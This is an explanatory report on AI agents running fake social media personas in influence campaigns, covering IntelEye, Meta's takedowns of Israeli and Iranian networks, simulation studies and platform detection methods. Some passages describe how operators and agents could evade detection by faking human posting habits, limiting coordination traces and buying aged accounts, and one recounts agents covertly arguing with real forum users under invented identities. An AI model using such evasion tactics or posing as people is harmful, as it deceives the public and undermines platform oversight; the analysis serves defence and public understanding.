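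A language model retains nothing between steps except what the software feeds back to it, so an agent needs stored notes on who the student is, whom she has talked to and what she told them. In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025) gave each agent on a simulated social network a persona and a memory of its past interactions.

*IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated network in which each agent's step took two requests to a model. In the first, the model chose an action from a permitted list. In the second, it wrote the text if the action needed any. The software then checked the choice against a set of rules before carrying it out. People still chose the goal and the limits, so the agents were autonomous only in how they pursued the goal.

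### How agents differ from bots and chatbots

A scripted bot follows rules that a programmer wrote beforehand. If a stranger asks the student which part of Atlanta she lives in, the bot will ignore the question or answer with a stock phrase. If the site moves its reply button, the bot may stop working. Olejnik and colleagues describe the bots of earlier campaigns as "repetitive, brittle, and poor at conversation".

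A person who drafts posts with a chatbot can answer a stranger's question well, but has to notice the question, copy it into the chatbot, and paste the reply back under the right account. The chatbot saves writing time, but the rest of the work still grows with the number of accounts. An agent can read the question, check its notes, and reply by itself, so a bigger network mainly needs more computing time.

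Many real operations fall in between. A programmer can write a script that follows fixed steps but asks a language model to word each comment. An operator can also leave routine likes to an agent and write the important posts personally. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), a study of the risks in Africa, uses the term "AI-assisted" for operations in which people manage several accounts with generative AI. Such operations need not be autonomous at all. Readers therefore need to know which tasks the software performed, and not only that a campaign "used AI", to judge how autonomous it was.

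### The work of a campaign, stage by stage

**Accounts.** People used to open accounts by hand, which is tedious because platforms ask for an email address or phone number and look for signs of mass registration. The operators of one Russian network in Meta's August report used phone numbers from the places where their personas claimed to live. An agent can fill in the forms, and US officials say agents did this in the campaigns the Times described. But an agent can't get a valid phone number just by generating text, so these checks remain an obstacle.

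Operators can buy existing accounts instead of creating new ones. Older accounts look less suspicious. Someone in Pakistan mass-produced about 575,000 accounts and left most of them dormant, and Meta thinks the aim was to sell them. The platform may already have closed the accounts by the time someone buys them, or may close them soon after.

People running fake accounts once had to invent each persona's biography, find a photograph and keep the details consistent. Generative AI now produces much of this material without an agent. In another Russian network, the same nonexistent analysts and journalists appeared in AI-generated profile photos and in videos where they spoke to the camera. An agent can also maintain the persona by staying in character for months.

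Some organisations have tried to combine audience research with the creation of personas. A Lawfare podcast discusses documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company, about a "Smart Propaganda System" that collects millions of data points a day, builds psychological profiles and generates personas. Such documents are better evidence of what a company wants to do than of what it has achieved. Personas can also contradict themselves if the stored notes about them are incomplete. For example, an account posing as a student from Atlanta may later mention growing up in Ohio, and a reader who checks its older posts will notice.

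**Posts.** Older campaigns employed writers and designers, often in shifts. Chatbots had already cut the cost of writing. An agent can also choose when to post, publish, see how many people responded and adjust the next post. But a single model writing for a hundred personas tends to give them similar opinions in similar sentences unless someone works to prevent it. Bad posts can also get through if nobody reads them before they are published.

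Replying to other users used to take the most labour in running fake accounts, because each reply depends on what a stranger has just written. It is also where agents have their clearest advantage over scripts. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) examines the comments that language-model agents left in a covert experiment on a live discussion forum, where they argued with real users under invented identities. After the experiment had ended, moderators and users objected to the hidden automation, the false identities and the profiling of people without their consent.

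That experiment shows that agents can argue about politics with people who don't know they are talking to an AI. The forum made this easier because its members had come to debate. Under an ordinary Instagram post, a thoughtful comment from an unknown account may get no reply.

**Coordination.** In a human operation, a supervisor hands out talking points and tells staff which posts to like. Another model can do this job. In the network that Olejnik and colleagues simulated, a "manager" received summaries of the campaign's progress and sent private instructions to the agents with public accounts, but could not post anything itself. Each campaign had ten phases, starting with studying the audience and drafting narratives, and the manager could send a campaign back to an earlier phase if it fell short.

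Accounts that constantly repeat and promote one another look connected, even when each post looks natural. This is one reason investigators study how accounts behave as well as what they write.

### IntelEye's accounts

Former employees of NSO Group, the Israeli spyware maker, founded IntelEye in Tel Aviv. According to The Jerusalem Post's report on the Times investigation, the company ran roughly 1,000 AI-powered fake accounts to manipulate political discussion before Israel's election. Its agents used a DeepSeek model and posted both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu.

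Maor Sellek, the co-founder, confirmed much of this but disputed the purpose. He told the Times that IntelEye had bought 10,000 accounts and handed control of them to autonomous agents, but that only about 1,000 worked. The agents commented on posts to boost engagement, but he said they were not very successful. He said IntelEye "does not operate influence campaigns" and called the project "defensive research and testing", meant to show how people could misuse models with weak safeguards and to improve detection.

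The two sides therefore largely agree on what the software did. The posts on both sides of the Netanyahu question somewhat support Sellek, because a paying client would usually want one side to win. But someone might also post on both sides to inflame the argument or to make the accounts look like a mixed crowd. Even if the purpose was research, the agents took part in a real debate before a real election. A closed simulation would have avoided that, though it would have revealed less about how platforms respond.

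Sellek's figures are useful because they come from the operator, but he had reasons to play down the project's effect. "Not very successful" could mean that the comments drew no replies, that the posts they supported gained no reach, or that the platforms kept removing the accounts. The Jerusalem Post reports no measurements that would distinguish between these possibilities.

IntelEye lost nine in ten of its accounts. The cause isn't public, and sellers may simply have supplied dead accounts, but either way the project ran short of usable accounts despite having a capable model. The remaining accounts, about 1,000, were still far more than a small team could run convincingly by hand. The case is good evidence that a private company can put agents in charge of a large set of accounts, but not that agents can open that many, because IntelEye bought its accounts.

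### Meta's "Mother-Child" network

The second case is the Israeli influence-for-hire network in Meta's August report. Meta removed 215 Facebook accounts, 4 Pages and 1,044 Instagram accounts, and traced them to people in Israel who probably worked for several clients. The network addressed people in eight countries: Britain and France in Europe, Angola, Gabon and Togo in Africa, and also Iran, Australia and the United States. It also had its own websites and accounts on TikTok and X.

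The network had two layers. The main accounts posed as local news sources, religious organisations, political activists and civic groups. The second layer consisted of clusters of cheap automated accounts meant to comment on the main accounts' posts. The operators called this tactic "Mother-Child".

Platforms tend to show a post to more people when it attracts comments, so the child accounts could help spread a mother account's posts by commenting on them, even if the comments persuaded no one. Older bots could do this too, but a hundred copies of "Great post!" look fake to readers and are easy for a platform to find. The Israeli operators connected their software to a commercial AI service that wrote comments to fit each post, so readers saw what looked like a lively discussion.

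Before France's 2026 municipal elections, the network created brands that criticised candidates and spread stories about the country's "Islamization". It posted partisan material in Togo and Gabon, and attacked the government in Iran and Angola. The operators also aimed a small group of bots at the New York mayoral campaign, spending only about $100 on advertising for it.

Meta describes the commenting accounts as automated and of "lower sophistication", but doesn't call them agents. A script that fetched a comment from a language model and posted it under a chosen account would fit that description. A campaign could automate its commenting this way without an agent, because the script would set where to post and what steps to take, and the model would only write the text.

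Similar numbers and the use of comments to boost engagement are weak evidence that IntelEye's thousand working accounts and the 1,044 Meta reported were one operation. Meta names no company, and its list of targets doesn't include Israel, where IntelEye's agents were active.

Neither case shows how the Iranian network was built or run. Meta reported no layer of automated commenters in that network. The Times described the Iranian and Israeli campaigns in the same article, but that is not evidence that they shared a method.

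### Simulated campaigns

Investigators see only the traces that real networks of fake accounts leave, so some researchers have built artificial social networks where they can record every step. Orlando and colleagues built one with 50 AI agents. They told ten to promote a political candidate and spread a campaign hashtag. The other 40 played ordinary users, with profiles based on real Twitter users from the 2020 US election. Half of these 40 agents leaned towards the campaign's views. All 50 ran on Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model.

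The researchers compared three arrangements of ten campaigner agents. In the first, the agents were told only their goal. In the second, they were also told who their teammates were. In the third, they reviewed their results every five rounds and proposed strategies, which a separate agent combined into a ranked list for them all to follow. Each arrangement ran three times, for 50 rounds each time.

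| Average result | Goal only | Teammates known | Shared strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of campaigners' re-shares that went to teammates | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Share of possible links within the team that existed | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Similarity of campaigners' posts (1 = identical) | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Overlap in what pairs of campaigners re-shared | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Re-shares per campaign post by ordinary users | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 |
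| Comments per campaign post by ordinary users | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.33 |

The agents coordinated almost as closely when they were told only who their teammates were as when they had a shared strategy. Orlando and colleagues say this suggests that a campaign may not need a central planner. The agents also proposed familiar tactics, which were boosting posts that were already doing well, sticking to common phrases and seeking out receptive users.

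According to the paper's main text, the agents received no explicit guidelines for coordinating, but according to the appendix, the instructions for agents who knew who their teammates were included "explicit instructions for coordination". If the appendix is right, some of the improvement may have come from being told to cooperate, and the behaviour was less spontaneous than it sounds.

The agents that knew only their goal also did well. Although they couldn't identify their teammates, 82% of their re-shares were of teammates' posts. They were probably just re-sharing posts that carried the campaign's hashtag, which were easy to find with ten campaigners among 50 users. On a real platform, agents with the same instructions would have to find one another among millions of people.

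The campaigners' posts were also more alike than those of ordinary users, scoring about 0.9 for similarity against about 0.6. Their shared hashtag and candidate explain some of this, but such similarity could make it harder to pass off a set of agents as unconnected people.

Olejnik and colleagues worked on a much larger scale, with 1,000 campaign agents among 10,000 simulated civilians in their main experiments. All of them ran on Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model from Google. One campaign tried to raise both trust in Russia and support for eating insects. A separate one tried to lower trust in public institutions. For each campaign, the researchers ran 13 pairs of simulations, one with the campaign agents and one without, and compared how far the civilians' attitudes moved on a scale from 0 to 10.

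All three attitudes moved in the direction the campaigns promoted. Trust in Russia rose by 0.130 points more than it did without the agents, support for eating insects rose by 0.132, and trust in public institutions fell by 0.336. About half of the civilians had some recorded interaction involving a campaign account.

The civilians didn't change their minds in the ordinary sense. When one of them came across a relevant post, a language model rated it, and a formula then adjusted the civilian's attitude:

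Δ = p × τ × u × r × λ × d × γ

Here, p is the model's rating of how persuasive the post is, τ is the civilian's trust in its source, and u is how readily the civilian's attitude changes. The factor r shrinks the effect of seeing the same post again, λ sets how fast the attitude can move, d is the direction in which the post pushes it, and γ is the rating model's confidence. The researchers chose the formula and its settings, so the size of the attitude change depends heavily on their assumptions. They say the results don't estimate real-world persuasion.

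The experiment is more informative about logistics. Agents carried a campaign from planning to evaluation, and the system also handled a further run with 10,000 campaign agents and 100,000 civilians. But that is one campaign agent for every ten civilians, a ratio that would require 100 million fake accounts on a platform with a billion real users. The agents in both studies also didn't have to get past a real company's checks on new accounts, which may have been IntelEye's biggest problem.

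### Warnings about "AI swarms"

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026), an article in *Science*, is the best-known warning about where this could lead. Its 22 authors include the Nobel Peace Prize laureate Maria Ressa and three of the researchers behind IO Factory. The article defines a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that have lasting identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying their tone and content, adapt to people's responses in real time, need little human oversight, and can work across platforms.

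The article warns mainly of false consensus. People often judge an opinion by how many others seem to hold it, and they give more weight to people who seem independent of each other. A swarm could post the same idea in many communities, in the style of each, so that one operator's message looked like the view of thousands of unconnected people. The article also warns of harassment by groups of fake personas that adapt to their victim's replies, and of text written to flood the web so that later AI models will learn from it.

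Schroeder and colleagues call these harms "conditional claims that may materialize", and say they depend on how platforms rank posts and how sceptical the public becomes. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, published nine months later, reports that the parts of a swarm are emerging, but that nobody has yet proved that fully autonomous networks are widely used.

As described so far, the two Israeli cases don't fully meet the definition. IntelEye gave its agents control of the accounts, which is close to minimal oversight, but The Jerusalem Post doesn't mention lasting memories or adaptation to feedback. Meta's child accounts varied their comments to suit each post and seem to have done little else.

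The simulation by Orlando and colleagues only partly supports the warning. It supports the idea that agents can organise themselves with little direction, but their posts became slightly more alike as coordination tightened. A dangerous swarm would have to coordinate and still sound like many different people. An operator could presumably instruct agents to vary their posts more, or use several models, so the similarity is a weakness of this set-up rather than a permanent limit. The study also used a model that was already old by late 2026.

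### The argument over open-weight models

The Times's sources said all the campaigns used Chinese open-weight models, and this renewed an argument about whether companies should release such models. Kyle Chan of Brookings had warned that developers have less power to stop the misuse of these models, and Adelson had warned that no company can "pull the plug".

Adelson's stronger statement is accurate for a copy that someone runs on a private machine, because the developer doesn't see the requests and has no account to close. The developer can publish a safer version but can't recall the old one. The Cipher Brief's *The Last Undefended Perimeter*, an opinion article, warns that a Chinese model able to carry out Russian-style influence doctrine is now "unrestricted and priced within reach of any actor". It adds that the US institutions set up to counter such operations are in transition, with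 nothing ready to replace them.

Propagandists can misuse closed models too. DiResta reports that Iranian propagandists have used Claude. The operators of the Israeli network that Meta identified generated their comments through a commercial AI service. A company can act only on misuse it notices, and a request for a friendly comment on a local news post looks harmless by itself.

Operators can run a campaign with either a closed model or a downloaded one, but with a closed model, the company that provides it also has a chance to notice. Meta found one of the Russian networks in its August report, the one with the invented analysts, after OpenAI shared information with it. If those operators had run a downloaded model on their own machines, OpenAI would probably have had nothing to share.

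A fake student needs an account to reach an audience, and a platform such as Instagram can close that account without knowing which model wrote her posts. Every network of this kind in Meta's August report used generative AI in some form, and Meta removed them all. Jackson and Hendrix (2026) report in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* that X removed a network of 200,000 accounts, though they don't say in their introduction whether AI ran any of them. But platforms usually remove accounts after the posts have appeared, and each company can act only on its own services.

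An open model probably offers little advantage over a closed one to an operator who needs a few hundred memes, because a closed model will often write them without objection. The advantage is larger for an operator who wants agents to run accounts around the clock, because a closed model's provider could detect the steady stream of suspicious requests. The officials described this second kind of campaign to the Times.

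American open models can do the same work as Chinese ones and would be just as hard to recall. The simulated propagandists in both studies ran on models from Meta and Google.

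## Who was behind it, and how was it found and removed?

News coverage often merges three claims about the fake American accounts: that people in Iran ran them, that the Iranian state backed them, and that a particular Iranian agency was in charge. The public evidence that the accounts were run from Iran is fairly good, though it depends on trusting Meta. The only public evidence of state backing is what unnamed US officials and researchers told the Times, and nobody has publicly named an agency. There is less doubt about the removal. If the Times and Meta were describing the same network, which seems very likely, Meta found the accounts itself and took them down.

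### Were the accounts run from Iran?

Meta writes that the people behind the accounts tried to conceal their identity, but that its investigation "found links to actors in Iran". Meta doesn't describe those links. The accounts' internet addresses alone can't have revealed them, because the operators used only proxy or hosting addresses in the United States and Canada.

A proxy is a server that passes on someone else's internet traffic. An operator in Tehran who reaches Instagram through a proxy in Ohio appears to be in Ohio. But the account may still hold clues to its owner's location. The owner may have used the same phone for a personal account, or given a recovery number that starts with Iran's country code. Posting times can also be a clue, because 8 a.m. in Tehran is 12:30 a.m. in Atlanta in summer. A supposed Atlanta student who posts every night from then until breakfast may be working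 an Iranian day shift. Meta hasn't said whether it relied on any of these clues.

The operators took trouble to look American, so it seems unlikely that someone else planted the Iranian traces to frame Iran. A person staging a false trail would want investigators to find it easily. However, outsiders can't check Meta's conclusion because they don't have its login records.

### Did the state back them?

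The operators' location doesn't establish who they worked for. Meta's August report gives several examples. The company linked a network run from France and Spain to freelancers who were probably working for Russians. It traced another, run from Ukraine and Bulgaria, to a single Ukrainian living in Bulgaria. The people behind the Iranian network aimed at Azerbaijan were themselves Azerbaijani. An operator in Iran could likewise be a government employee, a contractor, or a private individual who dislikes the Republican Party.

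Meta names a sponsor when it thinks it knows one. It attributed two Russian campaigns to ANO Dialog, which Moscow's city government founded in 2019. It linked ANO Dialog to Doppelganger, Russia's most persistent covert campaign, partly because both had used the same contractor. In another Russian case, Meta reported that some of the people involved had been suspected of ties to the Internet Research Agency, the "troll farm" that closed in 2023. It gave no sponsor or suspected ties of this kind for any of the three Iranian networks in the report, either because it didn't know who was paying or because it wasn't sure enough to publish.

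Facebook was similarly cautious in January 2019, when it removed a network after a manual review linked its accounts to Iran. Fortune (2019) reported that Nathaniel Gleicher, who spoke for Facebook about the case, did not say who might have ordered the campaign.

The claim of state backing comes from the Times's sources, and none of the reports that repeat the claim describes the evidence for it. The memes don't prove state backing, because a private opponent of the Republicans could have posted the same ones.

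Good evidence of state backing would show money or instructions passing from a government to the operators, such as a contract, salary payments, or messages in which an official approves a list of topics. Platforms rarely see such things, but an intelligence agency that has broken into an operator's phone might. The agency would have a strong reason not to publish what it found, because the operator would then know to get rid of the phone and the agency would lose whatever else it might have learned. Officials may also keep evidence secret to protect a criminal case or information from an ally.

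Those are legitimate reasons for secrecy, but they mean that a reader can't tell a well-supported finding from a confident guess.

Governments sometimes publish such findings under their own names. In a case separate from the meme accounts, RRM Canada, a Canadian government unit that monitors foreign information operations, published an assessment attributing viral Lego-style AI videos from a group called Explosive Media to a "state-linked network in Iran". "State-linked" is a looser term than "state-backed", but readers know which government office made the judgement and can ask it to explain.

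### Which agency?

No one has publicly tied the meme accounts to a specific ministry, military unit or contractor. Iran has several organizations that could run such a network, and US authorities have blamed some of them for earlier operations, but those cases don't show which of them, if any, ran this one.

US prosecutors indicted three Iranian agents over Iran's 2024 hack of Donald Trump's presidential campaign, naming them and describing what they allegedly did. The Council on Foreign Relations' October 2026 article *Are the U.S. Midterms Vulnerable to Foreign Meddling?* reproduces the FBI's wanted poster for the three. No comparably specific accusation has appeared against the people behind the fake activists and designers.

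In October, OpenAI disclosed that Iran had used fake journalists to get articles published. The summary of Langmoen's *How Iranian Operatives Used AI To Publish Fake Stories In US Media*, written for the US-funded broadcaster RFE/RL, doesn't connect those personas to the Instagram accounts, so the disclosure doesn't supply the missing information.

### How Meta found the network

Meta says only that it found the activity "as a result of an internal investigation". As far as Meta has said, this case didn't start with an outside tip, unlike the Russian one that began with information from OpenAI. In *Removing More Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior From Iran* (2019), Facebook credited a tip from FireEye, a US cybersecurity firm, with leading it to a network that had posted about US and British politics.

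Meta says it found the networks described in its August report through behavioural signals, technical indicators and network analysis, but it doesn't say which of these exposed the 35 accounts aimed at Americans. None of these methods requires anyone to judge whether a post sounds human.

Behavioural signals are patterns in what accounts do. Suppose a dozen apparent strangers in three cities all joined Instagram in the same week, and each tagged the same reporter within a few minutes. Their shared timing and target would suggest coordination, even if each account looked normal on its own. *A Network of Inauthentic Accounts Promoting Iranian Military Strength*, by the disinformation-tracking company Alethea, describes a real example on TikTok, where AI-generated women stood in front of fighter jets and invited viewers to Iran. Alethea noticed that most of the accounts dated from around February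 2026, a sign that someone had created them as a batch.

Technical indicators are traces of the equipment and connections behind an account. If the designer in San Diego and the student in Atlanta both log in from the same phone, they are probably the same person. Experienced operators know this and take precautions, but Meta still found two networks that had done so. According to Meta, the Iranian network aimed at Africa used "clean devices", which had no history that could connect the accounts, and the network aimed at Azerbaijan gave each of its brands separate operators and devices.

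Some precautions can create clues. Using a server in a data centre hides where a user is, but it may draw attention because few real designers in San Diego browse Instagram that way. It is weak evidence by itself, because many honest people route their traffic through other servers for privacy.

Network analysis maps the connections between accounts, such as who manages a page, who follows whom and who promotes whose posts. An investigator who is sure that one account is fake can follow these connections to others. Each fake American helped manage at least one meme account, so identifying a single fake student could have led Meta to her meme account, and then to anyone else who helped run it. Meta hasn't confirmed that its investigation worked this way.

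A platform needs to combine these methods because each can mislead on its own. Housemates share an internet connection, and real supporters of a cause may all tag the same senator on the same evening. If twelve accounts share a creation date, a device and a habit of promoting one another, coincidence is an unlikely explanation.

### Why better writing doesn't hide an account

A language model can give the Atlanta student perfect English, consistent opinions and a sense of humour, but none of these changes the date she opened her account or the phone she logs in from. Meta found the mostly dormant accounts from Pakistan even though, as it observes, dormant accounts "produce no content to classify", so it must have relied on something other than their posts.

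Ordinary users and journalists used to spot foreign accounts by their awkward English or by the same sentence appearing under ten different names. Convincing text defeats those methods, and outsiders can't see login records or device data. As the writing improves, they depend more on the platforms to tell them which accounts are fake.

Meta concludes that behavioural detection remains effective against operations that use AI. Its evidence comes from the networks it caught, and the report would not include any that escaped, so readers can't work out a success rate. Even those networks had time to operate, and the accounts aimed at Americans had gathered their followers before Meta removed them.

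### Could agents learn to behave like people?

Kyle Crichton's remark that agents can blend in counts against the case for behavioural detection, because an agent can imitate a person's habits as well as their writing. An operator could tell the student's agent to stay offline at night in Atlanta, take an hour to answer some messages, ignore others and follow a few local restaurants. Security researchers told the Times that more advanced systems might hold conversations that are hard to tell from human ones, according to Al Bayan.

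Meta partly agrees. It calls agentic AI a "qualitative shift" that it must prepare its defences for, and says the defenders' advantage is "likely not indefinite".

Of the three methods, behavioural signals are the most vulnerable, because an agent can most easily vary its timing and habits. Technical indicators are harder to fake. Each new persona needs a believable device, address and phone number, which cost money however capable the model is, and agents that run on the same server all carry that server's traces.

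Network analysis is also difficult to evade, because accounts often have to support one another to be useful. That support leaves a pattern, as it did in the simulation by Orlando and colleagues. Operators could reduce the pattern by limiting how much accounts interact, but they would lose much of the benefit of having a network.

A small network leaves fewer traces to hide. A few popular meme accounts can find an audience without other accounts boosting them, and thirty-one Instagram accounts that rarely interact would leave far fewer connections than the thousand or so in the Israeli network. It is encouraging that Meta found them anyway, but Meta has not said whether agents were running them, so the case doesn't show whether its methods work against agents.

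The platforms are also using AI. Axios reports that Meta has been investing in systems that detect fake accounts by their behaviour and remove them faster. Its staff can update those systems as operators change tactics, so agents that evade detection at first may be caught later.

### Who took it down?

Meta removed the accounts and passed information about them to US law enforcement. Neither Meta nor Axios names the agency or says what it did with the information.

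Removing the accounts cut them off from their followers, but it didn't stop the people in Iran from starting again. Meta writes that disruption "displaces threats; it rarely eliminates them". The company uses automated and manual checks to look for removed networks that try to return.

US intelligence agencies reportedly helped to trace the campaigns, but nothing supports Al Bayan's headline that they dismantled the network. Nobody has reported an American attack on the Iranian network's computers. Such an attack is conceivable, because the US government has acted against foreign operations before. The Miami Herald's *For the first time in a decade* (2026), an opinion article, describes the Election Security Group, a federal task force that uses intelligence on foreign threats to elections to issue warnings and conduct "offensive operations". The article laments the group's absence less than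 six months before the midterms.

It is less clear what TikTok and X did. Al Bayan's account of the Times story mentions no removals by either company, and no TikTok disclosure about the Iranian network has surfaced. In May 2024, by contrast, TikTok said it had removed thousands of accounts belonging to 15 covert operations in the first four months of that year, The Boston Globe (2024) reported. TikTok said one Chinese network had 16 accounts and 110,000 followers. The lack of similar figures this time may only mean that the fake Americans had no TikTok accounts.

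Google reports in its *Influence Operations Bulletin Q1 2026* (2026) that it closed two YouTube channels linked to Iran that criticised the US government in English. The timing and language fit, but Google does not mention a connection to the meme accounts, and other Iranian operations would match that description just as well.

### The US offices that used to track foreign influence

During the 2024 election, the Foreign Malign Influence Center regularly warned the public about foreign influence operations, in updates issued with the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect election systems. The center was part of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US intelligence agencies. ODNI's *Foreign Malign Influence Center* describes it as the government's primary organisation for combining intelligence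 on these operations. According to The Cipher Brief, the center played a critical role in uncovering Iranian, Russian and Chinese operations that year.

In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, announced she would shrink the center and move its functions elsewhere. In a fact sheet, ODNI called this "refocusing" and argued that the office as a whole had become "bloated" and taken on work outside its mandate, and that US intelligence suffered from leaks and politicisation.

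Critics disputed the reasons and the likely effect. The Alliance for Securing Democracy, a research group that studies foreign interference, called the center the last federal body dedicated to tracking state-sponsored efforts of this kind. The administration had already shut related units at the State Department, the Department of Homeland Security, the FBI and the Justice Department. According to The Cipher Brief's article, Gabbard falsely equated the center's work with censorship of Americans. An article for Just Security, a law and policy site, says that the center never recommended censoring particular sources and that, under a 2019 law, the government can't formally close it until 2028.

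CISA also cut back, and by November 2025 it had abandoned the Election Day situation room where it shared threat intelligence with state and local officials, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Elections Face Security Test as DHS Cuts Local Support* (2025). The administration ended federal funding for a national centre through which election officials share information about threats, according to OPB's *Voting officials fear DHS may actually be a threat to elections* (2026). In a survey cited by the Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute that opposes the cuts, 60% of local election officials said in 2025 that they were concerned about them.

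States have replaced some of these services with private ones, but they can't buy intelligence briefings, as an official named Simon said of Minnesota in NOTUS's *States Are Struggling to Replace the Election Cybersecurity Infrastructure Trump Dismantled*. In the same article, former CISA official Geoff Hale warned that the agency was retreating while Iran, Russia and China posed a growing risk to elections.

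Much of this lost support would have done little about fake meme accounts. In his October article for the Council on Foreign Relations, James Lindsay distinguishes foreign influence, which tries to shape what voters, candidates and parties think or do, from interference, which tries to disrupt the voting or the count. CISA's work with the states mainly protected against interference. The accounts posing as Americans were influence, and Meta found them without any reported government help.

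The cuts may have had more effect on what the public learned afterwards. Meta gave its information to law enforcement after the FBI had lost its dedicated unit, and the public learned of the claim of state backing from a newspaper citing anonymous officials. In 2024 the center might have included that claim in a public update. The update might not have contained the evidence either, but Congress and reporters could have questioned the office that issued it. Nobody has shown that the cuts are why there was no such update.

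### What officials said about Iran before the midterms

For the first time in nearly a decade, the intelligence agencies' annual public assessment of worldwide threats didn't describe foreign threats to US elections. Nextgov's *ODNI assigns two officials to lead intelligence coordination on election threats* (2026) reported the omission in May, along with the new appointments.

The clearest later statement came from Jim Himes, the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, about a new classified intelligence assessment that Congress had received. Matishak (2026), in *Democrat lawmakers say Russia is aiming to undermine party ahead of midterms*, reported on 21 October that Himes said the assessment listed Iran and North Korea among the countries engaged in influence efforts. He and Senator Mark Warner said it showed no country trying to hack election systems or change votes. They spoke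 mostly about Russia, and Matishak reports nothing from them about meme accounts or AI agents.

*Russia targets Democrats and Ukraine supporters ahead of midterms* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that Warner and Himes also said their access had improved under Jay Clayton, who had replaced Gabbard. But better briefings for senior members of Congress don't necessarily reach county election offices. Two days before the vote, CNN reported that US intelligence was tracking "familiar efforts" by Russia, China and Iran to influence voters, as quoted in Political Wire's *Election Officials Brace for Foreign Threats* (2026). Based on interviews with nearly a dozen election security experts, CNN also described the channels for passing such warnings to election officials as the weakest since the 2016 vote.

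## What was new, compared with Iran's other influence operations?

The only part of the Times's story without a known Iranian precedent is the claim that AI agents ran the fake American accounts. Iranian operators had already spent years posing as Westerners, writing to journalists under false names and posting partisan memes, and by 2024 they were using AI to write some of their material. In December 2025 Meta reported that Iran was second only to Russia as a source of the covert networks it had disrupted since 2017.

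### Endless Mayfly

In 2019 Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, exposed an Iranian operation it called Endless Mayfly. In 2025 Meta linked it to a series of operations that began in 2013 with Liberty Front Press, a network of supposed news and civil society organisations, and continued up to a group of websites aimed at the 2024 US election. Liberty Front Press was the first Iranian network Meta took down, in 2018. Meta attributed the whole series to the International Union of Virtual Media (IUVM), a propaganda group with close links to the Iranian government. IUVM is under US sanctions because the US government says the Revolutionary Guard owns or controls it.

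For most of that period, AI couldn't write a convincing news article, so people wrote the articles. They registered web addresses that closely resembled those of real newspapers, such as the Emirati daily Al-Ittihad, filled the sites with misleading articles, and sent readers there from social media. Later they stopped imitating newspapers and founded their own outlets, including one that covered the United States for Turkish readers.

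The operators also invented journalists and students, gave them social media accounts and used their names as bylines. They contacted real reporters and news outlets under these names, hoping to get their stories into the mainstream press. Meta says these approaches mostly failed. The operators sometimes reused a persona years later in a different campaign.

In 2026, the accounts aimed at Americans applied the same idea to social media by proposing "content collaboration" to journalists and politicians. In both cases, an invented person asked someone with an established audience to pass the material on.

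Many of Endless Mayfly's websites moved together from one set of hosting addresses to another in early 2024, which showed that they were connected. The newer sites also shared an unusual combination of analytics tags, plugins and page footers, which led to an Iranian web designer who had run a core part of the original network nearly ten years earlier. The designer's return suggests that some of these campaigns are run by a lasting organisation with experienced staff. Meta took seven years from the first takedown to name IUVM, so it may yet name a sponsor for the network it disclosed in August 2026.

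### ChatGPT and the 2024 election

By the 2024 US election, Iranian operators were using ChatGPT. On 16 August 2024, OpenAI announced in *Disrupting a covert Iranian influence operation* that it had banned accounts generating content about the presidential campaign and other subjects. Microsoft had already reported on some of the operation's websites, using the name Storm-2035.

According to OpenAI's *Operation “STORM-2035”* (2024), the operators used ChatGPT in two ways. They used it to write English articles of 700 to 900 words, which appeared on five websites, some posing as progressive and others as conservative. They also used it to write short comments in English and Spanish for more than a dozen fake accounts on X and one on Instagram. The X accounts included some posing as supporters of each main presidential candidate, and the Instagram account posed as a supporter of Scottish independence.

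The operators also asked the chatbot how to get more engagement on social media. One asked it for an article arguing that Microsoft's exposure of the operation proved Iranian cyber operations had more impact than Russian or Chinese ones. OpenAI never found the article online.

In February 2025, OpenAI's *Iranian influence nexus* connected this operation to the older one. Five ChatGPT accounts had produced a few articles and posts that appeared on websites or accounts tied to IUVM and to Storm-2035. The two operations, which researchers had tracked under separate names, evidently shared some staff or a supplier.

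Storm-2035 returned within a year. This time the operators typed their requests in Persian and asked for about a dozen posts at once, according to OpenAI's *STORM-2035* (2025). The posts then appeared on X accounts posing as people in the United States, Britain, Ireland and Venezuela. Many of the accounts had profile photos of young women whose faces were hidden behind their phones, and some of those photos seem to have come from Pinterest rather than an AI image generator.

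One account that usually posted in English about Scotland published a post in Spanish about Gaza. OpenAI thinks this may have been an operator's error. People make this sort of mistake when pasting batches of text into many accounts, so it gives some idea of how the work was organised. The operators used ChatGPT to write the text, but they chose the subjects and found the pictures themselves and, as far as the evidence shows, also did the posting.

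### The "kill chain" of an early network

The closest precedent for the fake Americans is the Iranian network that Meta disclosed in March 2026. It had 8 Facebook accounts, 2 Pages and 294 Instagram accounts, and mainly targeted English speakers in the United States. About 41,000 accounts followed it on Instagram and about 15 followed its Pages. The operators bought no advertising.

Meta examined the network using a "kill chain", a framework that divides an online operation into the sequence of steps its operators have to take. Defenders use it to find the earliest step where they could have intervened.

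The operation began on X in 2024 with dozens of accounts that posed as US residents and shared one another's posts. It expanded to Facebook and Instagram in the summer of 2025, according to The Record. Meta calls the network "early-stage" and says it caught the operation "in its infancy", but that describes only its presence on Meta's services, since the operators had already been active on X for about a year before they expanded.

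Next, the operators disguised the accounts, which they divided into "creators" and "amplifiers". The creators, such as the political scientist and the cartoonist, had detailed biographies and posted original material. AI produced several profile pictures for each creator, presumably because several photos make a person seem more real than one does. The operators also ran media brands, such as "Insighted 360", and mixed political posts with general news.

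The third step was to reach real people. The creators re-shared posts by prominent pro-Palestinian accounts, added their own captions and tagged the original authors. Meta thinks the aim was to get those authors to repost them. The amplifiers, which had much simpler profiles, liked and commented on the creators' posts to make them look popular.

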